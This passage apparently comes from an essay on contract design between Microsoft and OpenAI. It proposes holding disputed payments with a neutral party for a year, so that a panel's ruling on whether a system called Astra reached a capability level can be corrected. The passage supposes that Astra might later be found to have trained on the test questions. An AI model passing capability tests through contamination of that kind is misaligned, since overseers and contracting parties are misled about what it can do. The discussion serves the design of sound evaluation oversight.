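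A panel also needs the power to correct its rulings, which is difficult when money depends on them. If a ruling that Astra had reached the level ended OpenAI's payments, and someone later discovered that Astra had trained on the test questions, Microsoft would have to sue to recover its losses. The contract could avoid this by having OpenAI pay the disputed money to a neutral third party for a year after the ruling. During that year, either company could submit new evidence about the tests but could not reopen the definition of the level.
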